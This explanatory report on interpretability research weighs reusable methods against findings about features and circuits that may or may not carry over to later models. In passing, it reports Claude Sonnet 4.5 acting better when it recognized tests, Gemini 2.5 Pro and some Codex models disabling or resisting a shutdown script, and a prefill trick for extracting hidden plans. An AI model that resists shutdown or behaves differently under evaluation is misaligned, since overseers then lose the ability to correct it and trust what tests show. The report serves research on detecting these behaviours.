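# Durable Methods or Durable Findings: How Interpretability Research Bets on What Will Outlast Today's AI Models

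## What interpretability research produces, and why it might not last

Interpretability research studies how neural networks turn inputs into outputs. The field exists because developers "specify how models learn, but not what they learn" (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). A training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network does its task well, and researchers then have to work out what those numbers do. They call this work mechanistic interpretability when it examines the network's internal computation and not only its behaviour.

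An interpretability researcher may spend months studying a model that its developer then replaces, and the replacement may work differently. An anatomist who describes the liver, by contrast, can expect the next patient to have one. Interpretability researchers therefore have to choose whether to put their effort into tools they can apply to each new model or into findings they hope will still hold when the model is gone.

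### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Training sets the model's weights, which are numbers that stay fixed afterward. The model uses these weights to compute other numbers, called activations, that depend on the input.

Most current language models are transformers. In a transformer each token has its own list of activations, the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. A layer adds to the list and leaves the earlier contributions in place:

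activations after the layer = activations before it + attention output + MLP output

The attention part consists of several attention heads, which move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give (how much to "attend") to each earlier token, then copies information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, works on each token separately. It is made up of neurons, each of which produces a single number. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model that interpretability researchers have studied heavily, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, for a total of 144 heads.

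Researchers hope to find features and circuits among these parts. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that a model represents, such as the presence of a curve in an image or the fact that a name has occurred before. Often a feature corresponds to a direction in the activations, meaning a fixed pattern across many of the numbers. A researcher can then measure how strongly the feature is present by projecting the activations onto that direction. A circuit is a subset of a model's components, with their connections, that carries out a particular behaviour. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1 in which a car-detecting neuron combines window features in the upper part of its patch of the image with wheel features in the lower part.

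### Two examples: induction heads and indirect objects

A language model given the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" will probably continue with "sat". Part of the reason is a kind of attention head called an induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). If token B followed token A earlier in the text, an induction head makes B more likely after the next A.

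The mechanism uses two heads in different layers. A head in the earlier layer copies some information about each token into the activations of the next token, so the activations at "sat" record that "cat" came before it. At the second "cat", the induction head in the later layer attends to "sat" because of that record and raises the probability that "sat" comes next. A one-layer model cannot do this, because the later head depends on the earlier head's output. The rule works for any tokens A and B. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on random tokens repeated in the same order, where knowledge of English cannot help.

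Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and switched off attention heads more than 50,000 times. In models with more than one layer, induction heads appeared at the same time as a sudden improvement in in-context learning, which is the ability to predict later tokens better by using earlier ones. The evidence that the heads cause most of this ability is strong for small models without MLPs. For large models, Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that it is mostly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a little causal evidence. It reports switching off all the induction heads in three language models while they predicted artificial token sequences. Models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a model of 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number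 of other heads did little harm.

The other example concerns a single model. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, asked how GPT-2 Small finishes a sentence that begins "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Over 100,000 sentences of this type, the model gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues traced most of this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads, which together carry out a short procedure:

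1. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred twice.
2. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) steer the attention of later heads away from "John".
3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

To find the circuit, they worked backwards from the output using a technique they call path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence but replaced a head's activations along one chosen path with those it produces when the sentence contains three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" dropped sharply, that path had been carrying information needed for the task.

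The result was less tidy than the three steps suggest. Some heads normally do nothing for the task and take over only when a researcher disables the name movers. Two others make the correct answer less likely. Induction heads also play an unexpected role by helping to signal that "John" is a repeat. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs largely unexamined, and their circuit failed the hardest of their own tests for completeness. Still, the work has remained useful. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task in the same model, partly because new results can be compared with the published circuit.

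### Four kinds of output

Some of these results are broader claims than others. The narrowest are facts about one model. For example, head 9 of layer 9 in GPT-2 Small (counting from zero) is a name mover. That will always be true of those weights, but it gives no information about head 9 of layer 9 in any other model, because the numbering of the heads is an accident of training.

A fact about a class of models covers networks that nobody has examined yet. One such claim is that induction heads form in transformer language models with more than one layer. It relies on universality, the hypothesis that similar features and circuits form in different models. Theory can help support such a claim. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a minimal task with a modified transformer and proved that training moves the weights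 within a space of only 19 dimensions. In their experiments, three of those dimensions accounted for the emergence of the induction head, and the time until it emerged grew with the square of the input length. An explanation of why the heads form gives some reason to expect them in models that nobody has checked, though it is unclear how far the explanation applies beyond the simplified setting.

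General principles are claims about neural networks as a class, not about particular heads or features. The best-known candidate is superposition, the idea that networks store more features than they have neurons. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles. A network could therefore give every feature its own direction with only slight interference, provided that few features are present at once. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave a very small network 400 features to represent with only 30 neurons, so it had to either share neurons among features or lose some of them. It is less certain that large language models do this, and Barez and colleagues class superposition in them as a hypothesis.

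Interpretability research also produces methods, which are procedures for turning a model's weights or activations into claims about how the model works. Researchers can apply a method to more than one model. Path patching is a method, and nothing in it is specific to names or to GPT-2 Small. Probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are methods too. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a given property from the activations, and an SAE is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

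### Reorganization and the two bets

These findings may not apply to later models, which could do the same task by other means because of greater capability, a new training method, or a new architecture. In this report, reorganization means a change in the internal mechanisms a model uses for a task, large enough that earlier findings no longer describe how the model does it. If the name movers merely sat in another layer, the description of the circuit would still hold. But a later model might label every name with its grammatical role and take the answer from the label. It would complete the sentence just as well, so its answers would not reveal the change. The old findings would then mislead researchers who trusted them and kept monitoring the name movers.

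Later models might discard the mechanisms found in today's, but this has not been established. Barez and colleagues warn that when developers update a model after deployment, a mechanism may change while measured behaviour stays the same. In AI alignment, the "sharp left turn" argument is that capabilities could leap abruptly enough to defeat earlier safety work. The sudden arrival of induction heads shows that a mechanism can form abruptly within one training run, but not that old mechanisms are discarded. There is also some evidence of continuity. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) presents a case study in which finetuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data, reuses functions that neurons had already acquired. That is reassuring about a finetuned copy of a model, but a successor with a new architecture, trained from scratch,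 could still differ.

Given this uncertainty, researchers can place two bets. Those who bet on methods develop procedures they can rerun, which means applying an existing method afresh to a new model and retraining the method's own components if necessary. If the new model works differently, the rerun should reveal it. Those who bet on findings expect enough of what they learn from today's models to hold for later ones, either because the same features and circuits recur or because general principles apply regardless. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, writing in a joint publication from several laboratories, describe a similar choice between building "microscopes" and doing "biology". They want the field to shift towards biology now that the microscopes are good enough to answer many questions. In 2020, Olah and colleagues described the risk of betting on findings. If features mostly failed to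 recur, they wrote, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

The two bets overlap, though, because a method rests on assumptions that are themselves findings. Sparse autoencoders, for example, rest on the assumptions that concepts correspond to directions in the activations, that only a few features are active at a time, and that there are more features than dimensions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) questions how far each of these holds. If one fails in a new model, rerunning the method will still produce a dictionary of features, but the dictionary may not correspond to anything the model uses.

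Superposition is a finding still in dispute. Olah and colleagues introduced the idea after seeing a car feature in InceptionV1 spread, one layer later, over neurons that mainly detected dogs. They had also found neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding", and much of the field moved to learned dictionaries. Several lines of work challenged that conclusion in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description of a language model as SAE features do. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the original evidence, which he had helped to publish, had been misread, because no later part of InceptionV1 recovers the car feature from the dog neurons.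 He also reported that ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, made 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.

More measurements followed in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of one language model, and its loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. But inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token if loss may rise by the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the number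 needed rose about twentyfold. This test doesn't measure how many concepts each neuron represents, so it does not refute Cammarata, but it suggests that a model with clean neurons may not be easy to study. If Cammarata is right, a misread circuit in one image classifier influenced the field's choice of methods for years.

Findings depend just as much on methods. In another section of the joint publication that contains the microscope comparison, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that transcoders, relatives of SAEs that imitate the computation of an MLP, can "shatter" real structure in a model. Other researchers had found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Analyses of addition with transcoders instead found what look like entries in a lookup table, one for each combination of inputs. A catalogue of those entries would partly describe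 the method as well as the model.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Their title, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, refers to a study in which standard brain-scan statistics detected responses to human emotions in a dead fish. A finding that is this kind of artefact would probably fail to carry over to the next model, and researchers could easily mistake the failure for evidence that the new model is organized differently inside.

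## The case for cataloguing features and circuits

The best-known case for betting on findings comes from *Zoom In*, the 2020 essay in which Olah and colleagues described the car circuit in InceptionV1. They wanted interpretability to work more like cell biology, where scientists look closely at small parts and record what they find. The essay makes three claims:

1. Features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and they correspond to directions in the activations.
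2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study rigorously.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks.

The value of a catalogue depends on claim 3, the universality hypothesis. Olah and colleagues modelled their list on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two survive in modern biology, but the third, his account of how cells form, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought a strong version of their own view was worth stating even if part of it also turned out to be wrong. The dispute over neurons and SAE features concerns claim 1, and it matters because a catalogue needs some agreement about what counts as an entry.

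### Curve detectors

The main example in *Zoom In* is the curve detector. An early layer of InceptionV1 contains a family of neurons that respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron responds to one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves.

Four of the arguments concern what makes a neuron fire. When the researchers optimized an image to activate one of the neurons, the result contained curves. The photographs that activated it most strongly also contained curves, at the expected angle. Artificial drawings of curves also activated it, while straight lines and sharp corners had little effect. When the researchers rotated a photograph, the neuron gradually stopped firing and its neighbour in the family started.

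The remaining arguments concern the weights. A curve detector takes input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. The weights are positive for those that match the curve's orientation at each point along it and negative for those with the opposite orientation, so a person can read the weights as a procedure for finding curves. Later neurons use the output to detect curved shapes such as circles and spirals. The researchers also set all the weights by hand, using only their understanding of the procedure, and the resulting detectors behaved much like the trained ones. Few circuits in language models have passed a test this demanding.

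Curve detectors are easy to predict, but *Zoom In* also describes neurons that nobody seems to have expected. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine texture on one side of their patch of the image and smoothness on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. In a 2021 80,000 Hours interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said he had never heard anyone predict them. He was also surprised that about 5% of the last layer of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, concerned geography. A researcher who tests only for features they have thought of will miss features like these, which is one reason to go through a network neuron by neuron.

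The evidence that these features recur was much weaker than the evidence that they exist. Olah and colleagues found both curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four image classifiers with different architectures: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They also saw a couple of low-level features form in models trained on pictures of places instead of ImageNet, the usual collection of labelled photographs. They called this evidence "anecdotal". Earlier researchers had shown that neurons in different networks can be highly correlated, but highly correlated neurons can still detect different features, such as fur and dogs' bodies. A proper test would characterize several features, find the same features in many models, and check that the weights between them have the same structure. Olah and colleagues had not done this, and they didn't know whether features beyond low-level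 vision also recur.

### Why the same features might recur

Features and circuits should recur across networks because training rewards a network for doing its task well on its data, so networks with similar data and tasks should tend to learn similar solutions. Almost any collection of photographs is full of edges and curves, for example, so a curve detector should help almost any network that classifies photographs. If training usually finds such solutions, they will also turn up in networks that nobody has examined, and a careful study of one network will partly explain the others. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, called each universal feature "a stable foothold in the future models we study".

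How far features recur across models depends on how similar the training data are. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah said that networks trained on places share many early features with those trained on ImageNet but differ more and more in later layers. Networks trained on places have neurons for the viewing angle of a building, while ImageNet networks have many neurons for dogs and cats. CLIP also had familiar early layers, but its later layers had neurons unlike any Olah had seen before. One of them fires for the colour yellow, the written word "yellow" and the word "lemon". This is a problem for anyone who wants a catalogue for safety purposes, because the features that matter most for safety are probably abstract ones, such as those involved in social reasoning, and the early evidence for recurrence was weakest for abstract features.

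Even with identical data, a task might have several equally good solutions. Researchers often study this with modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder, as with hours on a clock. Zhong and colleagues reported that small networks learned different circuits for this task, which looked like a counterexample to universality. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) compared the overall shape of the networks' representations and concluded that universality might be true after all. Apparently two circuits can look unrelated at one level of detail and alike at another, so a catalogue has to specify the level at which its entries should match.

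The last step is to show when a catalogue saves work. Suppose that a full study of a feature takes *C* hours for each model, that checking a new model for a known feature takes *c* hours, and that a fraction *p* of known features carry over. Without a catalogue, a researcher spends *C* hours every time. With one, they spend *c* hours on the check and another *C* only if the feature is missing, for an average of *c* + (1 − *p*)*C*. The catalogue saves work whenever *c* is less than *pC*.

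This condition is easier to meet than it may sound. Olah and colleagues spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons, but they thought that two of their seven tests, optimized images and strongly activating photographs, together already gave quite strong evidence. If those two tests took a tenth as long as a full study, the catalogue would save time overall as long as more than a tenth of its entries carried over. This calculation leaves out false matches, where a researcher saves time but gets the wrong answer, for example by mistaking a fur detector for a dog detector.

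### If universality holds, and if it fails

Olah and colleagues wrote that research strategy should depend on how far universality holds. If it were true in the strongest sense, they could imagine researchers observing features across many models and compiling a "periodic table of visual features". At the opposite extreme, researchers could only study a few important models. They also allowed for worlds in between, where some lessons transfer and researchers have to learn others from scratch.

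Olah likes to compare this situation with anatomy. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he asked listeners to imagine early anatomists finding that every animal was completely different inside, with no organ like the heart common to many of them. Anatomy would be a dull subject, and *Zoom In* suggests that people would study only humans and a few domestic species. The comparison shows why universality would be valuable, but it gives no reason to believe in it. Animals have similar hearts largely because they inherited them from common ancestors. Two networks trained from scratch have no common ancestor, so any resemblance has to come from their data, their task or the way training works.

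*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes efforts to understand language models as "practically doomed to failure" if universality fails, because each network could then have its own procedure for the same task. Olah and colleagues thought the failure of universality "wouldn't be completely fatal". Their view seems right, since researchers could still analyze important models one at a time. But *On the geometry and topology of representations* points out that if small networks can learn unrelated circuits for one task, a large language model may contain several of those circuits at once, which would make even a single model harder to understand.

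For now, interpretability findings seem to carry over only partly from one model to another. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which models converge on the same algorithms, from strong universality, in which their internal representations converge as well. They find support for the weak version in attention patterns, features and circuits that recur across models. The strong version has less support, mostly from similarity measures that recent studies have found to be fragile. They warn that if only the weak version holds, even a complete understanding of one model may not generalize to others. A catalogue could still have an entry for induction heads, but researchers would have to find the heads again in each model.

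*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes a more precise version of the hypothesis, based on experiments with a two-layer transformer and the small language model Pythia-70m. It concludes that two networks trained from different random starting weights learn the same features, but that the directions representing them match only after a rotation, like two maps of a city drawn with different directions at the top. If this is right, researchers need to work out the rotation before they can use a direction from one model to find the same feature in another.

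SAEs have a related problem. *What, Where, and How* (2026) notes that researchers define SAE features separately for each model. Two models' dictionaries therefore have no built-in correspondence, and researchers have to match the entries.

### Collecting before explaining

Defenders of cataloguing argue that sciences tend to start with catalogues, even though a list of features is not a theory of how networks work. Lindsey and colleagues credit the careful cataloguing of variations in finches' beaks with inspiring the theory of evolution. They conclude that because a model's mechanisms are hard to guess, researchers should first look at it with as few assumptions as possible and then test specific hypotheses.

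In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn add the example of spectral lines, the pattern of colours that a chemical element emits. Scientists had recorded these lines well before Niels Bohr used them to work out how electrons behave in atoms. Olah and Jermyn also argue that a young field can't go straight to testing hypotheses, because it may not yet have thought of the right one. A physicist in the 1800s who listed every plausible source of the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear fusion, and no experiment comparing the listed sources could have corrected the omission.

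These collections all proved useful, but nobody cites the ones that didn't. Olah and Jermyn admit that it is very easy to fool oneself with this sort of research. Their main safeguard is to trust patterns too complex to be noise or a product of the measurement, such as the weights between curve detectors. This works well against noise but is harder to apply when the method itself produces structure, as with the lookup-table features that transcoders find in models doing addition.

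Large catalogues already exist. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) introduced a tool in June 2026 for exploring more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models. In November, Neuronpedia, a public interpretability platform, announced on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, that it covered 8.6 million neurons from nine models, along with 1.3 million community explanations. A periodic table of features would also need to match features between models, which these collections do not yet do.

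But some old findings already help people study new models. On the page for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, Neuronpedia's *HeadVis* lets users search for heads by their "induction score". Because Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by behaviour, anyone can look for them in a transformer released years later. A head with a high score may not matter as much in the new model as induction heads did in the old ones, so the score is only a starting point for a study.

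### Findings as warnings

A finding might be useful even after models change enough to make it false. Olah and colleagues argued that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. By the same reasoning, a person who understands a circuit should be able to predict which changes in a later model would break it. For example, if a new architecture prevented later attention heads from reading what earlier heads had recorded, a researcher who understood induction heads could predict that the usual kind would not form, and would know to look for a replacement.

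Olah illustrates the general point with the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. The law works well until the gas condenses into a liquid, and predicting that exception takes a finer-grained theory. He suggests that interpretability could similarly predict exceptions to scaling laws, the smooth curves that relate a model's error to its size or the computing power used to train it. The original paper on scaling laws shows a lump in one such curve, at the transition from one-layer to two-layer networks. Olah thinks induction heads, which need two layers, probably caused the lump. But he was explaining an exception that people had already seen, which is easier than predicting one.

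Cataloguing circuits may also help researchers anticipate sudden changes during training. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* describes experiments in which researchers held parts of a network's computation fixed and traced the abrupt appearance of induction heads to three interacting sub-circuits, each of which develops continuously. If other capabilities that appear suddenly also have components that develop gradually, researchers who had catalogued those components could watch for them. Nobody knows yet how often sudden capabilities develop this way.

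A warning like this is only as reliable as the catalogue entry it is based on. Someone who knew about the name movers in Wang and colleagues' circuit, but not about the heads that take over when the name movers are disabled, would have predicted a failure that doesn't happen.

### Most circuit studies cover one model

The main objection to the catalogue is that researchers have rarely checked whether its entries apply to more than one model. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that most circuit analysis examines a single model, and often a single checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved at one moment in training). Researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 Small typically don't know whether it also exists in GPT-2 Medium, in a copy trained from a different random start, or earlier in the same training run. Some findings are narrower still, such as attribution graphs,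 which diagram how features influence one another on the way to an output. Lindsey and colleagues' collaborators note that each graph covers only one prompt. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

This objection is strong against the current catalogue, but it doesn't refute universality. Researchers who have studied only one model have no evidence either way about the others. The remedy is replication, and Biderman and colleagues recommend studying mechanisms in several settings. They also recommend describing a mechanism by its procedure rather than by the neurons that carry it out, and cite some evidence that procedures are more consistent. They consider induction heads a success because later studies tested their link with in-context learning in other settings and found complications as well as confirmation.

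Researchers have to show more than that a feature recurs across models, though. Biderman and colleagues recall selective neurons in image classifiers, which respond only to particular classes of image. These neurons looked ideal for a catalogue because each had one clear meaning. Later work found that they harmed the networks' performance and were left over from early training. A catalogue that recorded only how clear they were and how often they appeared would have given them a prominent place. To avoid that mistake, researchers have to test what each feature contributes in every model where they find it, and they can't spend thousands of hours on each one.

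## The case for methods that can be rerun on each model

Researchers who doubt that catalogued findings will carry over to new models can invest in the procedures that produce those findings. Two versions of this argument appeared in December 2025. Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind argued that researchers should pick concrete tasks and solve them with the simplest methods that work. Jacob Steinhardt, a co-founder of the research organization Transluce, argued that researchers should train AI systems to do the interpreting. Nanda's team and Steinhardt both care more about being able to study the next models than about what is known about today's.

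### What work on today's models contributes

The DeepMind team used to aim for a complete mechanistic understanding of neural networks, a goal known as ambitious interpretability. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains why the team gave this up for what they call pragmatic interpretability. They now judge research by whether it helps the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence) go well.

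Nanda and colleagues distinguish a project's contribution to understanding some phenomenon from its contribution to methodology, meaning knowledge of how best to solve a type of problem. They conclude that the contributions relevant to safety are "mostly about methodology", even though interpretability looks like a field devoted to understanding. The systems they worry about don't exist yet, and most facts about a model far from those systems will be of no direct use, but studying such a model can show which procedures lead to true explanations. They make an exception for findings that matter for safety in themselves.

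Their example is a study of entity recognition by Javier Ferrando and Oscar Obeso, who used SAEs to investigate why language models make up facts. They came across features that seemed active only when the model could recall facts about the person or thing in the text, and others that seemed active only when it couldn't. They then tried steering with these features, which means adding or subtracting their directions in the model's activations to change its behaviour. This made the model make up answers to questions it couldn't answer, or say "I don't know" to simple ones.

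This would make a good catalogue entry, but Nanda and colleagues think the study mattered more as evidence that SAEs can find things nobody was looking for. The search that found the features did not take refusals to answer into account, so the features' effect on refusals was a real test of the method.

The argument depends on the assumption that evidence about a method is more likely to hold for new models than evidence about a mechanism. This is plausible because one method can succeed on two models that work differently. But both kinds of evidence come from old models, and either may fail to hold for new ones.

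Nanda and colleagues also don't count toy models or GPT-2 Small among the settings most likely to be useful, because researchers can too easily end up studying "weird quirks that will not generalise". By that reasoning, the most valuable part of Wang and colleagues' work on indirect objects was path patching, and the 26-head circuit mainly showed that the method could find a circuit.

### Proxy tasks

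If methods are the main product, researchers need a way to tell good ones from bad ones, and they can't try them on models that don't exist yet. Nanda and colleagues therefore recommend proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for goals concerning future ones. They consider a proxy task good if success on it would convince you that you had made progress towards the goal.

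Suppose researchers want to stop future models from acting differently when they are being tested. Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed misaligned behaviour in 0% of cases in alignment tests but had become much better at recognizing tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic computed the difference in activations between a prompt indicating a test and one indicating a real user, then subtracted that direction from the model's activations. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Suppressing test awareness in Sonnet 4.5 is a proxy for suppressing it in more capable models. Researchers still have to check that the direction doesn't also contain something related to misalignment, because subtracting it could then have caused the bad behaviour. Nanda and colleagues doubt that this happened.

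The team came to value proxy tasks after a frustrating year with SAEs. For months it tried to reduce approximation error, a measure of how much is lost when an SAE reconstructs a model's activations, without knowing how low the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda said he didn't learn much in the first half of 2024. The team learned more once it asked what SAEs could do. SAEs were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but simpler methods beat them when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for.

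A proxy task can also test understanding. In one exercise, some researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and others tried to discover it. Nanda and colleagues like this exercise but admit it was far from perfect. The investigators had a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so they could do part of the investigation with a clever text search.

Any proxy can go wrong if researchers optimize for it too hard. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The team recommends that researchers keep looking for ways their proxy could diverge from their goal. This is sensible, but it gives them no way to notice a divergence that appears only in a model nobody has built.

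As an example, one commenter on the post noted that researchers can get some current models to reveal secrets by writing the start of the answer for them, such as "My secret plan is". A more capable model might recognize the trick, so success today could be misleading. The commenter suggested training a current model to recognize the trick, then testing methods on that model. Nanda was open to using artificial models for narrow tests like this, but he prefers a real model whenever one shows the problem. He thinks researchers who explore an artificial model freely may discover things that are true only of that model.

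### Simple methods first

The team's other main recommendation is to start with the simplest methods and turn to something more complicated only when these fail. The simple methods include changing the prompt, steering, training probes and reading the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Added complexity brings more settings to tune, more code and more places for bugs, and the burden is worst on the largest models. Anyone who plans to rerun a method will face this extra work each time.

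The team applied this advice to a case in which a model seemed to resist being shut down. Researchers had given Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down if it asked for the next problem before finishing them all. The model could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Without needing to look at the activations, the team saw from the chain of thought that the model treated the instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown as conflicting. When the team changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

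Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. By repeating the test on these models, Palisade could find out that the explanation for Gemini didn't fully cover another company's models. This clearly illustrates the bet on methods, but it also shows a limit of the bet, because Nanda and colleagues couldn't investigate the closed Codex models and could only guess at why they resisted.

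### If future AI is fundamentally different

Nanda and colleagues address the worry that AGI might be nothing like today's language models. They say anyone who expects this should be less excited about their approach, but also about almost all other empirical safety work. If AGI comes soon, they expect the first truly dangerous systems to look fairly similar to current language models. If it takes longer, they still think trying hard to understand the newest models is a fairly robust strategy, because researchers who do so will adapt as the models change.

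They concede that the more fundamental science of deep learning may look like a safer choice to people who expect a big change. But they think it is hard to know what will transfer, and admit that "much of what the mech interp community does anyway doesn't transfer well". For those who want to work on durable topics, they suggest ones that have stayed relevant for years and across architectures, such as superposition.

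The first part of this answer is stronger than the second. A researcher who always works on the newest model should notice a reorganization sooner than one who is still mapping GPT-2 Small. But noticing a change is easier than having a tool that works on it, and the admission about poor transfer could apply to methods as well as findings. Superposition itself is now in dispute, so an idea's long relevance apparently doesn't guarantee that it will last.

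Nanda and colleagues would also prefer to leave some problems for later. For example, some future models might reason in activations instead of words. The team considers detecting deception in such models extremely important, but finds it hard to study productively now because they are so unsure what the models will look like. A researcher following their advice would wait for a better proxy, and would then have less time to develop a method.

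### Does usefulness crowd out discovery?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that choosing projects by their expected impact steers people away from important science. He argued that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the biggest breakthroughs will help. Newton and Darwin would have struggled to predict how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before inventing the theories. Ngo asked readers to imagine them considering only plans that would work within ten years, the period in which Nanda and colleagues want their own work to prove useful.

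David Bau, who runs an academic interpretability lab, used the history of Venetian glass to make a similar argument in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025). The glassmakers of Murano had a thriving trade in spectacles around 1600. When Galileo improved the spyglass, the Venetian Senate doubled his salary because it could reveal distant ships. Nobody had a practical reason to point one at the sky, but Galileo pointed his there anyway and saw the moons of Jupiter.

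A reader replied that Galileo wasn't idly curious, because he hoped to help answer the great scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed and added the debate about whether the Earth orbits the Sun to the text. The corrected story is less of a problem for the pragmatic view. Although Galileo didn't have an application, he had a question and an observation that could help answer it, which is close to what Nanda and colleagues ask of exploratory projects.

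Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and they want some of the field to do it, though they disagree among themselves about how much. They think the field already has too much curiosity-driven work, because many researchers enjoy it most, so they argue that an additional researcher should choose directed work instead.

The team recommends that researchers who do explore set a time limit, ideally two weeks, and then look for a task that could show whether their insight is real. In one project the team supervised, Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model backtracks to reconsider. The researchers guessed that the base model could already backtrack but was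 bad at telling when to do it. They tested this with a task they had not chosen at the start, in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model only signaled when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, made a more general argument in reply to Ngo, that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Nanda agreed, saying he didn't expect anything to "solve" alignment but thought incremental work could reduce the risk a lot. Ngo later clarified that he considered pragmatic interpretability more principled than many other kinds of safety work, but he still thought that work without deeper scientific aims could easily do harm, and that relying on it meant relying on luck. They seem to disagree mainly about whether work without those aims can be relied on to help, and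 examples from the history of science won't settle that.

The best evidence for the objection is the pragmatic side's favourite success, the work on Sonnet 4.5, which began when Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards treating a test as real use. Researchers led by Christina Lu also went well over the two-week limit, spending a month or two on the vague question of what the "Assistant" character in a language model is before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it. Nanda and colleagues admit that Lu's project might have gone nowhere if it had started with proxy tasks. They attribute Lindsey's successes to unusually good judgement and early access to new models, and don't expect most readers to have either. They may be right, but then the time limit is only a rule for people without those advantages and doesn't describe how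 discoveries happen in general.

Yogesh's *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes the choice too stark when it tells researchers to "commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric". Discovering a hidden goal moves a metric, and it is hard to do reliably without understanding something about the model.

### Training assistants to do the interpreting

Even pragmatic research needs people to choose the hypotheses and check the results. Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from 2024, has about 2.3 million neurons. If a person spent ten minutes on each, that would take about 380,000 hours, or 190 years of full-time work, not counting the time needed to study how the neurons interact. Analysis by hand takes longer for larger models and has to be repeated for each new release.

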